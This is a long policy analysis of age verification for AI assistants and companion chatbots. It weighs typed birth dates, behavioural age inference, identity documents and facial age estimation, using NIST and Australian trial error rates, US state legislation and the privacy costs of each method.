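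The claim about motives is true of some AI products and false of others. Getting past the age check on a whisky brand's website gave a teenager access to cocktail recipes and branded golf shirts, but not to whisky. On a companion app, it gives access to the conversation itself. According to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a third of American teenagers found talking to AI companions as satisfying as talking to real friends. These teenagers have a strong reason to enter an earlier birth date, but a 15-year-old who wants help with algebra has little reason to if the assistant accepts 15-year-olds.

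Companies in both industries also have a reason not to check ages too closely, but it is stronger for AI companies, which gain from every additional hour of use. An extra visitor was worth little to a beer brand's website. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026), in a summary of a bill called the CHATBOT Act, complained that some chatbot companies use rewards and notifications to keep children talking. The incentive is weaker where a company can keep a teenager as a user after learning their age, as OpenAI does with its teen version. Character.AI loses much of its appeal to a teenager once it learns their age, and Anthropic loses the user altogether.

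Like the alcohol trade associations, AI companies wrote their own rules before legislators did. But the alcohol associations agreed on written codes, while OpenAI, Meta and others each set their own terms. Legislators have also responded much faster to chatbots than they did to alcohol websites. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026.

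### The conversation as evidence

After a visitor enters a birth date, an alcohol brand learns almost nothing more about them from its website, whereas an AI assistant's operator receives text in which users may reveal their age.

For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers held 1,050 scripted conversations, without logging in, with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. Some scripts stated a child's age or school grade. Others only hinted at it through second-grade sums or a favourite cartoon, with spelling typical of that age. After each prompt, the researchers asked the assistant how old it thought the user was.

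When a script stated a child's age or grade outright, the assistants answered with an age under 13 at least 93 percent of the time. They did so in only 19 percent of cases after a single hint, and in 42 percent after six hints in a row. After six hints, the assistants recognised 10 of 15 scripted five-year-olds as children, but only one of 15 scripted 11-year-olds, whose writing is more like that of older users.

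None of the assistants ended any of the 720 conversations with a scripted child, though the companies' policies generally bar children under 13. The researchers call this "willful ignorance". The charge is fair where a child has typed "i am 9 years old", since the company has that statement and does not act on it. It is weaker where the child only hinted at their age, because an assistant's ability to guess the age when asked does not mean that anyone at the company has judged it. The tests covered only people without accounts, and OpenAI began predicting the ages of account holders late in the testing period.

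Teenagers may be easier to identify than 11-year-olds. A single teenage prompt, such as one about an Advanced Placement exam or the varsity soccer team, led to a guessed age between 13 and 17 in 78 percent of cases. But the adult prompts were about topics such as salary negotiations and family dinners, so the test gives little evidence of how often an assistant would mistake a teacher, a parent or an adult student for a teenager.

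Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tried to distinguish minors from adults who resemble them in conversation. They built 8,328 artificial Chinese dialogues in which many of the adults were students, took professional exams or had problems like a teenager's. A mention of school is weak evidence by itself, because the speaker may be remembering their own schooldays or asking on behalf of a child, so the system had to quote words from the dialogue and link them to the speaker. Its F1 score for minors was 6.4 percentage points higher than the score from simply asking a model from the same family. F1 combines the share of minors a system finds with how often it is right when it identifies someone as a minor. When there was too little evidence, the system answered "not a minor", which Zhang and colleagues stress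 does not verify that the speaker is an adult.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used a language model to pick out Reddit posts by people aged 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was correct on 95 percent of the posts it attributed to teenagers, but it missed 26 percent of the teenagers' posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and a chatbot account usually contains far more text than one post. Still, a company that waits for convincing evidence in a user's messages will miss teenagers who reveal little about themselves.

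### What an assistant can do about a minor

A whisky website can only show or withhold its pages. An assistant can keep answering chemistry questions while declining to play a girlfriend, so a company can move a user to a teen version on weaker evidence of age than it would need to close the account. This depends on the teen version working. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. According to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and the parent received no alert. Longer conversations on similar themes, up to an hour, also produced no alerts. Some other safeguards worked. The tester's account was already in the teen version,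 so better age checks would not have helped her.

The timing of the harm differs too. Finding out a 16-year-old's age after they have seen a vodka advertisement is too late to prevent the exposure. The chatbot harms that worry people mostly build up over weeks, as a user comes to rely on the assistant for comfort, so a company that discovers a user's age after ten days can still prevent most of the exposure. But acting on that discovery may hurt the user. In the teenage Reddit posts, users described guilt, grief and distress over their AI companions even though they knew they were talking to software, and changes to a platform or interruptions to its service were among the things that upset them.

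AI assistants have no equivalent of the courier who can check a buyer's age when delivering alcohol, and there are more ways around their age checks than around those on an alcohol brand's website. Another company's app may run on the same model with a looser age rule. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and use without an operator asking for a birth date. Alcohol marketing had a similar gap in the unofficial brand pages on Facebook.

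Teenagers also lose more when an AI assistant turns them away. A 15-year-old refused by a distillery's website loses nothing of value, but one refused by a general assistant may lose a tutor that classmates still have. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, rejects comparisons with alcohol and cigarettes. Ambrose argues that every brand of alcohol harms children because it contains the same substance, while chatbots differ from one another, and research has not shown them to cause damage on a similar scale. This is a good reason to spend less on excluding minors from a general assistant than from a liquor shop, but it doesn't make a typed birth date more reliable.

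### A 15-year-old with an adult's birth date

Suppose a 15-year-old opens an account with an assistant and gives a false birth date in 2004. For four weeks she asks about quadratic equations and the causes of the First World War. In the fifth week she asks the assistant to play her boyfriend, and from then on she talks to it most nights.

| Check | When the company could learn that she is a minor | How she could avoid it |
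|---|---|---|
| Typed birth date | Never | She already has |
| Record of refused dates | Never, because it did not refuse her first date | She already has |
| Age signal from the app store | When she first opens the app | Use the website, or a phone with a wrong age on it |
| Identity document or selfie at sign-up | Before her first question | Borrow a document or an older friend's face |
| Prediction from account activity | After days or weeks | Keep an adult's habits |
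| Reading her messages | When she mentions her age or school year | Say little about herself |
| Proof of age before romantic role play | In week five, at her first request | Borrow a document or an older friend's face |
| No romantic role play for anybody | Never, but the assistant declines in week five | Reword the request, or go elsewhere |

During the homework weeks, little harm is done if the company is wrong about her age. Her questions could also come from a history teacher or a parent helping with homework, so a company that treated every such account as a teenager's would wrongly block many adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version after OpenAI extended age prediction worldwide. Some of them thought that proving their age would invade their privacy.

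A user's messages may become a poorer guide to her age by her fifth week with an AI assistant. She may be role-playing a 22-year-old nurse, and the character's age is no evidence of her own. The useful clue may be a remark from the second week about her sophomore English class. A company that looks only at the current conversation would miss it, while one that keeps a running assessment of the account might catch it.

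If the prediction software classifies her correctly in week six, ChatGPT moves her to the teen version. It still tutors her in history but stops playing her boyfriend, after a week or two of nightly conversations. On Claude she would lose both, unless she got past the Yoti check.

She might also stay in the adult version. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the software mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. If that rate applied to teenagers like her, about one in eight would remain in the adult version. OpenAI staff raised this problem when the company was planning a mode that could produce erotic content, because misclassified minors would be able to use it.

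The best time to ask a user for proof of age is probably when she first makes a romantic request. By then the company knows what she wants, she hasn't yet formed an attachment, and adults who never ask for role play don't have to prove anything. This is also the closest an assistant can come to a courier checking ID at the door. But it is hard to define which requests should trigger the check. Ambrose asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation", and a company afraid of penalties might demand identification from a teenager or adult who asks about coming out.

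### Should the law require age checks for chatbots?

Common Sense Media supported a New York bill that requires operators to determine that a user is not a minor before providing features such as simulated companionship. The organization argues that a rule for companion apps alone would miss much of the problem, because more young people use general assistants, which can cause the same harms. It also argues that children who begin with schoolwork and move on to personal matters are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. It cites no measurement of that effect, but the 15-year-old above never opened a companion app, so a rule limited to those apps would not have covered her.

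The bill passed unanimously. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, more than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental-health practitioners endorsed it. Governor Kathy Hochul has since signed it (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, October 2026).

Some supporters of mandatory age checks would apply them only to companion chatbots. *Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, would require these chatbots to verify that users are at least 18 and then delete the identifying information. People could still use general assistants for work or study without an age check, but the rule would not cover a 15-year-old's role play with a general assistant.

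Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company has fixed the teen version, and the test results give him grounds for this. But if the only check is a typed birth date at sign-up, a limit of 18 would give every teenager who now tells the truth a reason to lie, and OpenAI would lose its easiest way of identifying them.

Business groups opposed the New York bill mainly because of its breadth. In its May memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), the Business Council of New York State objects that adults would have to prove their age before using ordinary functions. By its reading, the "unsafe" features included a chatbot's use of the word "I" and any memory longer than 12 hours, so an AI tutor that told a pupil "I think you did a great job" would break the rule. The council also notes that the bill had no exemption for educational tools, which could hurt pupils whose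 families can't afford a private tutor.

A supporter can reply that the bill required proof of age only for those features, so a company could leave them off and not ask anyone for proof. That reply is convincing for sexual role play but weak if it means the default assistant can't say "I". The council was commenting on an earlier version of the bill than the one Hochul signed, so its examples are more useful as a warning about loose definitions than as a description of the law.

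The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) warned that the bill could push minors towards foreign or underground companion apps beyond the reach of American law. CCIA gave no figures, but some displacement is plausible, since young people appear to have turned to shops and friends after the bans on online e-cigarette sales. It also wanted the protections to cover only children under 13, to match COPPA. That would leave the 15-year-old unprotected even if the company knew her age.

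Ambrose opposes age checks for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would switch it on once, in the settings of the child's device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block that content. Adults would have to do nothing, and chatbot companies would collect no extra personal data. The weakness is that the flag is optional, and many parents help set up their children's under-age accounts. If the 15-year-old's parents never set it, the assistant would treat her as an adult. The flag would mostly help families that already supervise their children's devices. Even so, it is better evidence of age than a date the child types, because a parent sets it before the child has a reason to lie to a particular app.

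A law can also lead to age checks without requiring them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made this argument against the CHATBOT Act in July 2026. The bill states that it does not require age verification, but it gives companies duties towards any user they have reason to believe is a minor. EFF expects companies afraid of liability to ask everybody for identification or a face scan. It also notes that the government doesn't demand parental permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book. Child-safety groups fear that a chatbot will adapt to a minor over weeks of nightly use, which a library book can't do. The library comparison is fair for homework help, however.

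### Making the product safe for everyone

An alternative is to regulate what chatbots do rather than who may use them. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law of this kind, drafted for three consumer, privacy and children's groups. For all users, it would limit how companies profile their emotions, ban advertising based on their conversations, and require an hourly reminder that they are talking to a machine. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), more than 70 organisations supported the model, and legislators have introduced versions of it in seven states and in Congress.

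These rules would apply to the 15-year-old even though the company thinks she is 22. Some of them might not help her much, since the users in the Reddit study became attached to companions they already knew were artificial, and an hourly reminder of that would give them no new information. The strongest provision would make the company switch off any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, but only for users it "knows or should know" are under 18. Winters and colleagues therefore make fewer protections depend on age, but they leave open how a company would find out a user's age.

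A California law signed in September 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. A company that gives everyone these protections doesn't need to ask for a birth date, and a false one would not remove them.

In 2003, the FTC reasoned that a typed birth date may be enough for alcohol websites whose content has little appeal for minors. By the same reasoning, a typed date could be enough for an AI assistant that treats every stranger as a possible 15-year-old.

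Adults would lose features under this approach, and companies may not stick to it. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, gives OpenAI as an example of a company that barred its chatbots from producing sexual content for any user, with occasional failures. OpenAI later planned an adult mode, having said that age prediction would let it "treat adults like adults". A company could drop romantic role play from a general assistant without losing most of its customers, because it is one of hundreds of uses. Replika, however, sells an artificial partner. Making it suitable for a 15-year-old would remove what many of its adult users came for, so its operator has to tell adults from minors.

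## How accurate are the stronger checks, and how often are they evaded?

A company that must tell adults from minors, such as the one behind Replika, can ask for an identity document, check a record that a bank or phone operator already holds, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from behaviour. Documents and records contain a real birth date, so most of their errors occur when the date belongs to someone other than the user. Selfies and behaviour give only estimates. Error rates are best measured for selfies, because government testers have run age-estimation software on millions of photographs.

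### Identity documents

In an identity check, software examines the user's document for signs that it is genuine, compares its photograph with a selfie or short video of the user, and calculates the user's age from the birth date on the document. Some systems read the data from a chip in the document instead of a picture of it, and Lueks and colleagues consider the chip data more reliable.

The comparison uses face recognition, which tests whether two photographs show the same person. Age estimation uses one photograph to estimate how old a person is, without establishing who they are.

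Once the first two steps have succeeded, errors in the third are very unlikely. In the 2011 alcohol test, drivers made some deliveries after misreading a genuine licence. Software that read the date would have refused those deliveries.

Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance from document checks as high. They base that rating on the strength of official documents, not on a measured error rate, so we can't compare it directly with the percentages for faces. False passes still happen when someone uses a forged document, or uses another person's real document and the face match wrongly succeeds. The checks also wrongly block adults who have no suitable document or can't take a clear enough picture of it.

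Documents work less well for lower age limits. German law requires people to have an identity card only from the age of 16, so a service with a minimum age of 13 can't expect its youngest legitimate users to own one.

### Bank, card and phone records

In a record check, the user logs in to an organisation that already knows their age, such as a bank, health insurer or phone operator. That organisation passes on the age, or confirms only that the user is over 18. Lueks and colleagues rate this method as high too, provided the organisation saw an official document when the user signed up.

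A mobile operator's age record is for the account holder, who may not be the person using the phone. If a parent pays for a teenager's phone contract, the operator may have only the parent's age on file.

Payment cards are weaker evidence unless the issuer gives them only to adults. The buyers aged 18 to 20 in the 2011 alcohol test all paid with prepaid Visa cards, so a shop that treated any working card as proof of age would have served them.

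In the alcohol evidence, the only error figure for record checks comes from one supplier, whose outside database service could not verify 14 percent of customers more than a decade ago. If an AI company got similar results today, about one in seven users would need another kind of check, and most of those users would probably be adults.

### Estimating age from a face

Developers train age-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The software then estimates the age of a new face, and the operator compares that estimate with a threshold.

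The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true ages, whether the estimates are too high or too low. If software estimates the ages of three 17-year-olds as 16, 18 and 21, its errors are 1, 1 and 4 years, and its mean absolute error is 2 years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent test, which any developer can enter. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025) reports that the lowest average error on the same set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. The 2025 update covers 33 programs. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in US immigration offices, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for Regula's software to 5.9 for Hangzhuo AIlu's.

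Accuracy also depends on picture quality. The newest program from Yoti, the company that checks disputed ages for Anthropic, had an error of 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be closer in quality to the webcam pictures.

An average error of two or three years makes no difference for a 40-year-old proving she is over 18, but it can decide the result for a 17-year-old. The average also doesn't show whether the guesses are too high or too low. A program that always guesses three years too young and one that always guesses three years too old both have a mean absolute error of 3 years, but if the minimum age is 18, the first refuses every 16-year-old and the second admits them all.

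*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes software that had an average error of 2.94 years but wrongly rejected 21.4 percent of eligible people at an age threshold of 60. Allowing a margin around the threshold reduced this only to 11.0 percent.

The same paper points out that a model trained on declared birth dates learns to match those dates, so its measured accuracy shows how well it agrees with the declarations, not with people's true ages. This matters for any company that trains or tests age software on its own accounts. If many 14-year-olds on a platform have entered adult birth dates, the software learns to classify users like them as adults, and a test against the same dates would count those mistakes as correct.

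### What happened at the gates of 13 and 16

The Australian government funded a trial of age checks before its social media law took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers age estimation. Most test subjects were school pupils, so the trial has unusually good data on teenagers. The table shows how often the software made the wrong decision when operators used no buffer age.

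| True age | Gate at 13 | Gate at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% wrongly passed | 25% wrongly passed (all under 13) |
| 13 | 24% wrongly blocked | 38% wrongly passed |
| 14 | 10% wrongly blocked | 59% wrongly passed |
| 15 | 6% wrongly blocked | 73% wrongly passed |
| 16 | 1% wrongly blocked | 14% wrongly blocked |
| 17 | 1% wrongly blocked | 9% wrongly blocked |

These averages cover seven systems at the gate of 13 and six at the gate of 16. The testers left two other systems out of the second average because they performed very badly, so it overstates how well the systems on the market performed.

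More than half of the 14-year-olds passed as 16 or over, so the software typically overestimated their age by at least a year. Of the 10-year-olds, 45 percent passed when the minimum age was 13. The trial's headline average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years applies only to the best systems. For teenagers in these tests, average errors ranged from 2.3 to 3.0 years.

The trial concluded that an operator could reach 95 percent accuracy at a gate of 13 by admitting only people with an estimated age of at least 16. That doesn't follow, because a higher bar keeps out more 12-year-olds but also wrongly rejects more 13- and 14-year-olds, some of whom the software was already rejecting. In the trial, 98.7 percent of 16-year-olds passed the gate of 13, but only 86.1 percent passed the gate of 16.

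The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* described age assurance as effective. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, re-analysed the data and concluded that no system met real-world requirements. It said one recommended system would treat more than 40 percent of 10-year-olds as over 16. The trial's average for all children under 13 was 25 percent, so the group's figure probably comes from one of the weaker systems.

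But the group is right that facial estimation alone can't enforce a limit of 16. The Age Check Certification Scheme largely agrees, calling it a misunderstanding to expect the software to apply an exact age limit. It recommends a buffer, with a second check for people near the limit. This works better at 18 than at 16, because fewer 16-year-olds have a document for the second check.

### Asking for ID from anyone who looks under 25

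Shops use a buffer age because staff can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by looking. Under the British practice Challenge 25, they ask for ID from any customer who looks under 25, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. A cashier who overestimates a 17-year-old's age by seven years would therefore still ask for ID.

NIST tests software with the same buffer age and several others. The table gives results for four of the programs in the August 2025 update. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that makes no errors.

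| Program | 17-year-olds passed, buffer age 25 | 17-year-olds passed, buffer age 28 | Adults asked for proof, buffer age 25 | Adults asked for proof, buffer age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula (000) | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| Perfect program | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

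The adult columns give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and seven of those 54 ages are below 25. With the buffer, even a program that estimated every age correctly would therefore require proof from 13 percent of these adults. Yoti's program requires proof from fewer only because it overestimates the ages of some people under 25, a tendency that also lets more 17-year-olds through.

The burden falls almost entirely on young adults. If 40 percent of an AI companion's adult users were aged 18 to 24, a program that estimated every age correctly would still send all of them for further proof under a buffer age of 25. Better software can reduce that number only if it lets the operator lower the buffer.

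The Australian trial suggested that false passes at an age limit of 18 fall close to zero once the estimated age reaches 21 or 22. In NIST's tests, however, several programs still passed more than one 17-year-old in 20 at a buffer age of 25. An operator choosing a buffer should use NIST's results for the particular program.

Newer programs have improved on some measures. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that software from Dermalog had the lowest false-pass rate in the Challenge 25 test in May 2026, at 1.7 percent with a margin of error of one percentage point.

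### The same software at an alcohol checkout

A buffer age of 25 protects much less where the legal age is 21, as it is for alcohol in the United States, because the margin is four years instead of seven. In NIST's test, Regula's program classified 12.0 percent of 20-year-olds as 25 or older, and Yoti's classified 24.2 percent that way. Raising the buffer age to 28 cut those rates to 3.1 and 7.3 percent. An American shop that copied the British buffer age of 25 would sell to many 20-year-olds without asking for ID.

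During the Australian trial, retail pilots built facial age estimation into checkout terminals and shopping apps to help decide whether customers who had not already shown ID could buy products such as alcohol and vapes. Such pilots can show how many adults get through the checkout without a document, but finding out how many minors do requires sending under-age test buyers, as researchers did for online alcohol sales.

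In Serve Legal's in-person tests, staff did not ask 22 percent of the under-25 shoppers for proof of age, which is close to the rate at which Yoti's program passed 20-year-olds and nearly twice the rate for Regula's. This comparison is rough and probably favors the software, because NIST used well-lit photographs and the shoppers may have been older than 20. But a terminal can run the check on every sale, while staff sometimes forget to ask.

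In 2024, Patrick Grother, who leads biometric testing at NIST, told an industry summit that age estimation was potentially as effective as checking the birth date on an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. That is plausible for keeping out 17-year-olds if the best programs pass only people they estimate to be 28 or older. But age estimation is not as effective as a genuine ID for deciding whether a particular customer is 17 or 18.

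### Some faces are harder than others

Error rates vary with sex and place of birth. Among people aged 14 to 17, Yoti's newest program judged 5.6 percent of girls and 0.8 percent of boys to be 25 or over. Among 17-year-olds, it passed 12 percent of girls born in East Asia and 0.6 percent of boys born in Eastern Europe. Regula's program passed 7 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and fewer than 1 percent of boys born there.

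Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of slides on the NIST programme, reports that the best software has an average error of 1.8 years for Eastern European men and 3.3 years for East African women. An operator can hardly set a different buffer for each group, so it has to choose one that works for the group with the highest false-pass rate. Everyone else is then asked for proof more often than necessary.

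Age-estimation programs also tend to misjudge the same person in the same way each time. In its first round of tests, NIST ran six programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. They nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years. The estimates also varied from day to day, but averaging several selfies would remove only that variation, not the five-year error. A 16-year-old who looks old for her age may therefore pass repeatedly, while a 26-year-old who looks young may have to show a document every time.

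Because age estimates vary from day to day, a teenager whose estimate is just below the buffer on one selfie may be above it on the next. Operators therefore need to limit retries, for the same reason that alcohol websites needed to remember refused birth dates.

Giving the software an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age can help correct for an unusual face. In NIST's tests, this cut the average error of an Idemia program from 3.02 years to 1.99. However, the operator has to obtain a dated photograph of the user, which removes some of the privacy advantage of a quick selfie.

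### Inferring age from behaviour and text

A company that infers age from behaviour decides how strong the signs that a user is underage must be before it acts. If it requires stronger signs, it blocks fewer users by mistake but lets more underage users through.

Companies have published almost no error rates for this method on their AI assistants. The best-known is a leaked figure, cited by Keegan, that OpenAI's system misclassified 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. Both figures date from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

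A false-pass rate means little without the matching false-block rate, because a company could cut the 12 percent to zero by treating every user as a teenager. False blocks do happen, even to people who pay for the Pro version, as TechRadar found in complaints from adults in teen mode. TechRadar suggests that newer accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers make them more likely. The false-block rate can't be calculated from complaints, because adults who never notice the restrictions don't complain.

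How accurately language models guess age from text alone depends heavily on what the user reveals, as the scripted chatbot conversations showed. The model in the study of teenage Reddit posts missed teenagers at more than twice ChatGPT's leaked miss rate, though it could use only one post for each guess.

### A worked example with a million accounts

In this invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 10 percent belong to minors. Its age-inference software catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

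1. There are 100,000 minors. The software flags 90,000 of them and misses 10,000.
2. There are 900,000 adults. The software flags 45,000 of them.
3. It flags 135,000 accounts in all, and a third of them belong to adults.

If only 2 percent of the accounts belong to minors and the software is as accurate as before, it flags 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults. Adults now make up 73 percent of the people it flags, because there are fewer minors to find and more adults to mistake for them.

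| Minors' share of accounts | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| 2% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | 73% |
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 2,000 | 35% |

The first row resembles Character.AI, where about one American account in ten had a declared age under 18. An assistant that accepts only adults probably has a smaller share of minors, closer to the other rows. Such services also close accounts they suspect belong to minors, so in the second row's case they would shut out nearly three adults for every minor. The third row shows the benefit of waiting for stronger evidence, although in practice this would also miss more minors.

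By the same arithmetic, when the Reddit model attributed a post to a teenager, it would be right less often in a group with a smaller proportion of teenagers, even if it recognised them equally well.

Most services let flagged users prove their age, which corrects some errors and adds others. Suppose that all 90,000 flagged minors in the first row are 17 and take a selfie test with Yoti's program and a buffer age of 25. At NIST's rate of 6.7 percent, about 6,000 would pass and return to the adult version, bringing the number of minors there to about 16,000. In practice, most flagged minors would be younger than 17, so fewer would pass.

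More adults would have to show a document than the separate error rates suggest. Many of the 45,000 flagged adults would be students, because students ask about homework and are active at the same hours as teenagers. Students are also the adults most likely to look under 25, so the selfie would send them on to a document check. Adding the selfie helps a 45-year-old teacher who was flagged by mistake, but does little for a 19-year-old.

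### How often do people evade the checks?

Nearly all the error rates above are for people who weren't trying to fool the check. NIST used official photographs, and its test excludes disguise and other deliberate deception. Hanaoka notes that operators usually need separate software to detect such attempts. In one test in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026), evasion cut the share of under-13s whom one model correctly rejected from 84.9 to 53.3 percent.

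Laboratory results show what determined users could do, but not how many try. Evaluations of Australia's social media law come closer to measuring that. In the eSafety survey of spring 2026, 42.1 percent of children aged 10 to 15 still had an account on a restricted platform. The most common explanation, from half of those children, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. More than a third had listed an age of 16 or over. Neither figure counts children who got past a facial or document check, and the first suggests that many were never given one.

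A child who does face a stronger check may not need to evade it. In the Australian trial, 73 percent of 15-year-olds passed a facial check for 16 that had no buffer, just by looking at the camera. If a platform uses such a check, a regulator that finds many 15-year-olds with accounts can't tell from the number alone whether they evaded the check or the software misjudged them. The platform could distinguish these cases by recording which method admitted each account.

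There is less evidence from Britain. Ofcom's surveys of children's recorded ages predate its child-protection codes, and it cancelled the survey round that might have shown whether the codes made a difference.

Studies of state e-cigarette rules in the United States show a different kind of evasion, in which buyers and sellers avoid the rule without defeating a check. Online sellers kept selling flavoured products after California banned them, and young people in states that banned online sales seem to have turned to shops and friends. An AI company could mistake the same pattern for success, because its records would look the same whether a teenager who failed its age check moved to an app without one or stopped using companion chatbots.

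## What do stronger checks cost in privacy and access?

Typing a birth date does little to keep minors out, but it also requires little from adults. Someone who enters Aberlour's website gives no name, needs no camera or identity card, and leaves almost no data worth stealing. An adult who would rather not share a real birthday can type any other date that is old enough, just as a 15-year-old can to get in.

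Stronger checks reduce privacy and access mostly for adults, because a service has to check everybody to find the minors. Suppose a service has a million accounts, a tenth of them held by minors. If it required a document at sign-up, 900,000 adults would have to show one so that the service could turn away 100,000 minors. If minors held 2 percent of accounts, 49 adults would have to show a document for every minor. With a tenth of accounts held by minors, running age-inference software first would cut the number of adults who need further proof to 45,000, but the company would have to profile all million accounts.

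### What each check collects

| Check | What it collects | Who holds it | For how long | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed date on a whisky website | A date, true or false | The website, if it stores anything | Often just a cookie with the result | The date |
| Selfie, Yoti for Claude | A picture of the face | Yoti | Until the check ends | Pass or fail |
| Document, Yoti for Claude | A picture of the document | Yoti | Until the check ends | Pass or fail |
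| Bank or phone login | Nothing new | The bank or operator, which already has it | As before | "Over 18", or sometimes a name and full birth date |
| ChatGPT age prediction | Topics, hours of use, age of the account | OpenAI | While predictions run on the account | A probable age group |
| Licence scan, IDScan's Basic plan | Images of the licence | IDScan's cloud | Indefinitely | The scan and the details on it |

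An identity document contains far more than an age check needs, and Lueks and colleagues point out that the firm doing the check usually did not already have that information. A bank already has the customer's details, so a bank login creates no new copy. But the bank may learn which service the customer is trying to open, such as a companion app, and the customer may want to keep that private. An outside firm that checks selfies or documents typically learns this too, because the check happens just as the user asks for access. Some designs prevent this by separating the check from the visit.

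Lueks and colleagues argue that selfie checks put privacy at risk because a face is sensitive data that people can't replace after a leak, as they would a password. Selfies seem the least intrusive of these checks, and the companies that sell them call them privacy-friendly because they need no name or document.

The firms that check ages for AI companies say they delete the evidence. According to Anthropic, Yoti erases the selfie, the document images and any other personal data as soon as it has checked the age, and Anthropic never sees them. Fortune (2026) reported that Persona, which works for OpenAI and Character.AI, could store users' information for up to seven days when Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, tested its checks on a small number of users. Terms can differ between clients, so Persona may keep a ChatGPT user's driving licence for a different length of time.

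Keeping documents even a few days longer gives a thief more to find. If 10,000 people a day send a firm their documents, it will have about 70,000 people's documents on file if it deletes them after a week, and 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. Quick deletion helps less against an intruder who stays in the system for months and can copy each day's documents before they are deleted. The best protection is never to store the images.

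Anthropic also says that auditors have examined Yoti under SOC 2, a standard for reporting on how a company protects its customers' data. An audit is better than an unsupported promise, but users can't see how the auditors reached their conclusions, and Lueks and colleagues write that outsiders usually can't verify such audits or the software behind them. France's data protection authority concluded in 2022 that no age-estimation product fully met its standards for both reliability and privacy. The software has improved since, but users still can't confirm that their pictures are deleted.

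### Proof of age next to a chat history

Attaching a legal name to an AI companion's records could expose a person to blackmail or end a career, because those records may contain months of conversation about loneliness, sex, illness or a failing marriage. A beer company's record of a visitor might show that they looked at cocktail recipes one evening, which would embarrass few people if their name were attached.

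Anthropic keeps identity documents separate from conversations by having Yoti handle the documents. Google checks cards and IDs itself, so one company handles both the identity check and the conversations, although it often already knows who owns the account. An age check reveals little that a company couldn't already find out about a subscriber who pays by card. It reveals the most about someone who signed up to a companion app with a throwaway email address and an invented name, and that person may have the most to hide.

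The checking firm's records can be revealing even without the conversations. For example, they could show who had proved their age to use a romantic chatbot.

Age inference requires no documents, and most users don't notice it. Lueks and colleagues list it as the method least likely to inconvenience anyone, but object to it because it works better the more data a company collects. A company that relies on it has a reason to keep old conversations, discourage use without an account and resist calls to collect less data. An adult who deletes her chat history or rarely signs in gives the software less evidence of her age, so she may look more like a teenager.

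Inferring a user's age adds only modest intrusion if a company uses only the data it already has, and only to guess an age group. An assistant has to process a user's messages anyway to answer them, and advertising platforms have profiled people for years. Some forms of inference go further, and the Australian government's trial of age checks included systems that drew on outside sources such as electoral rolls and email history.

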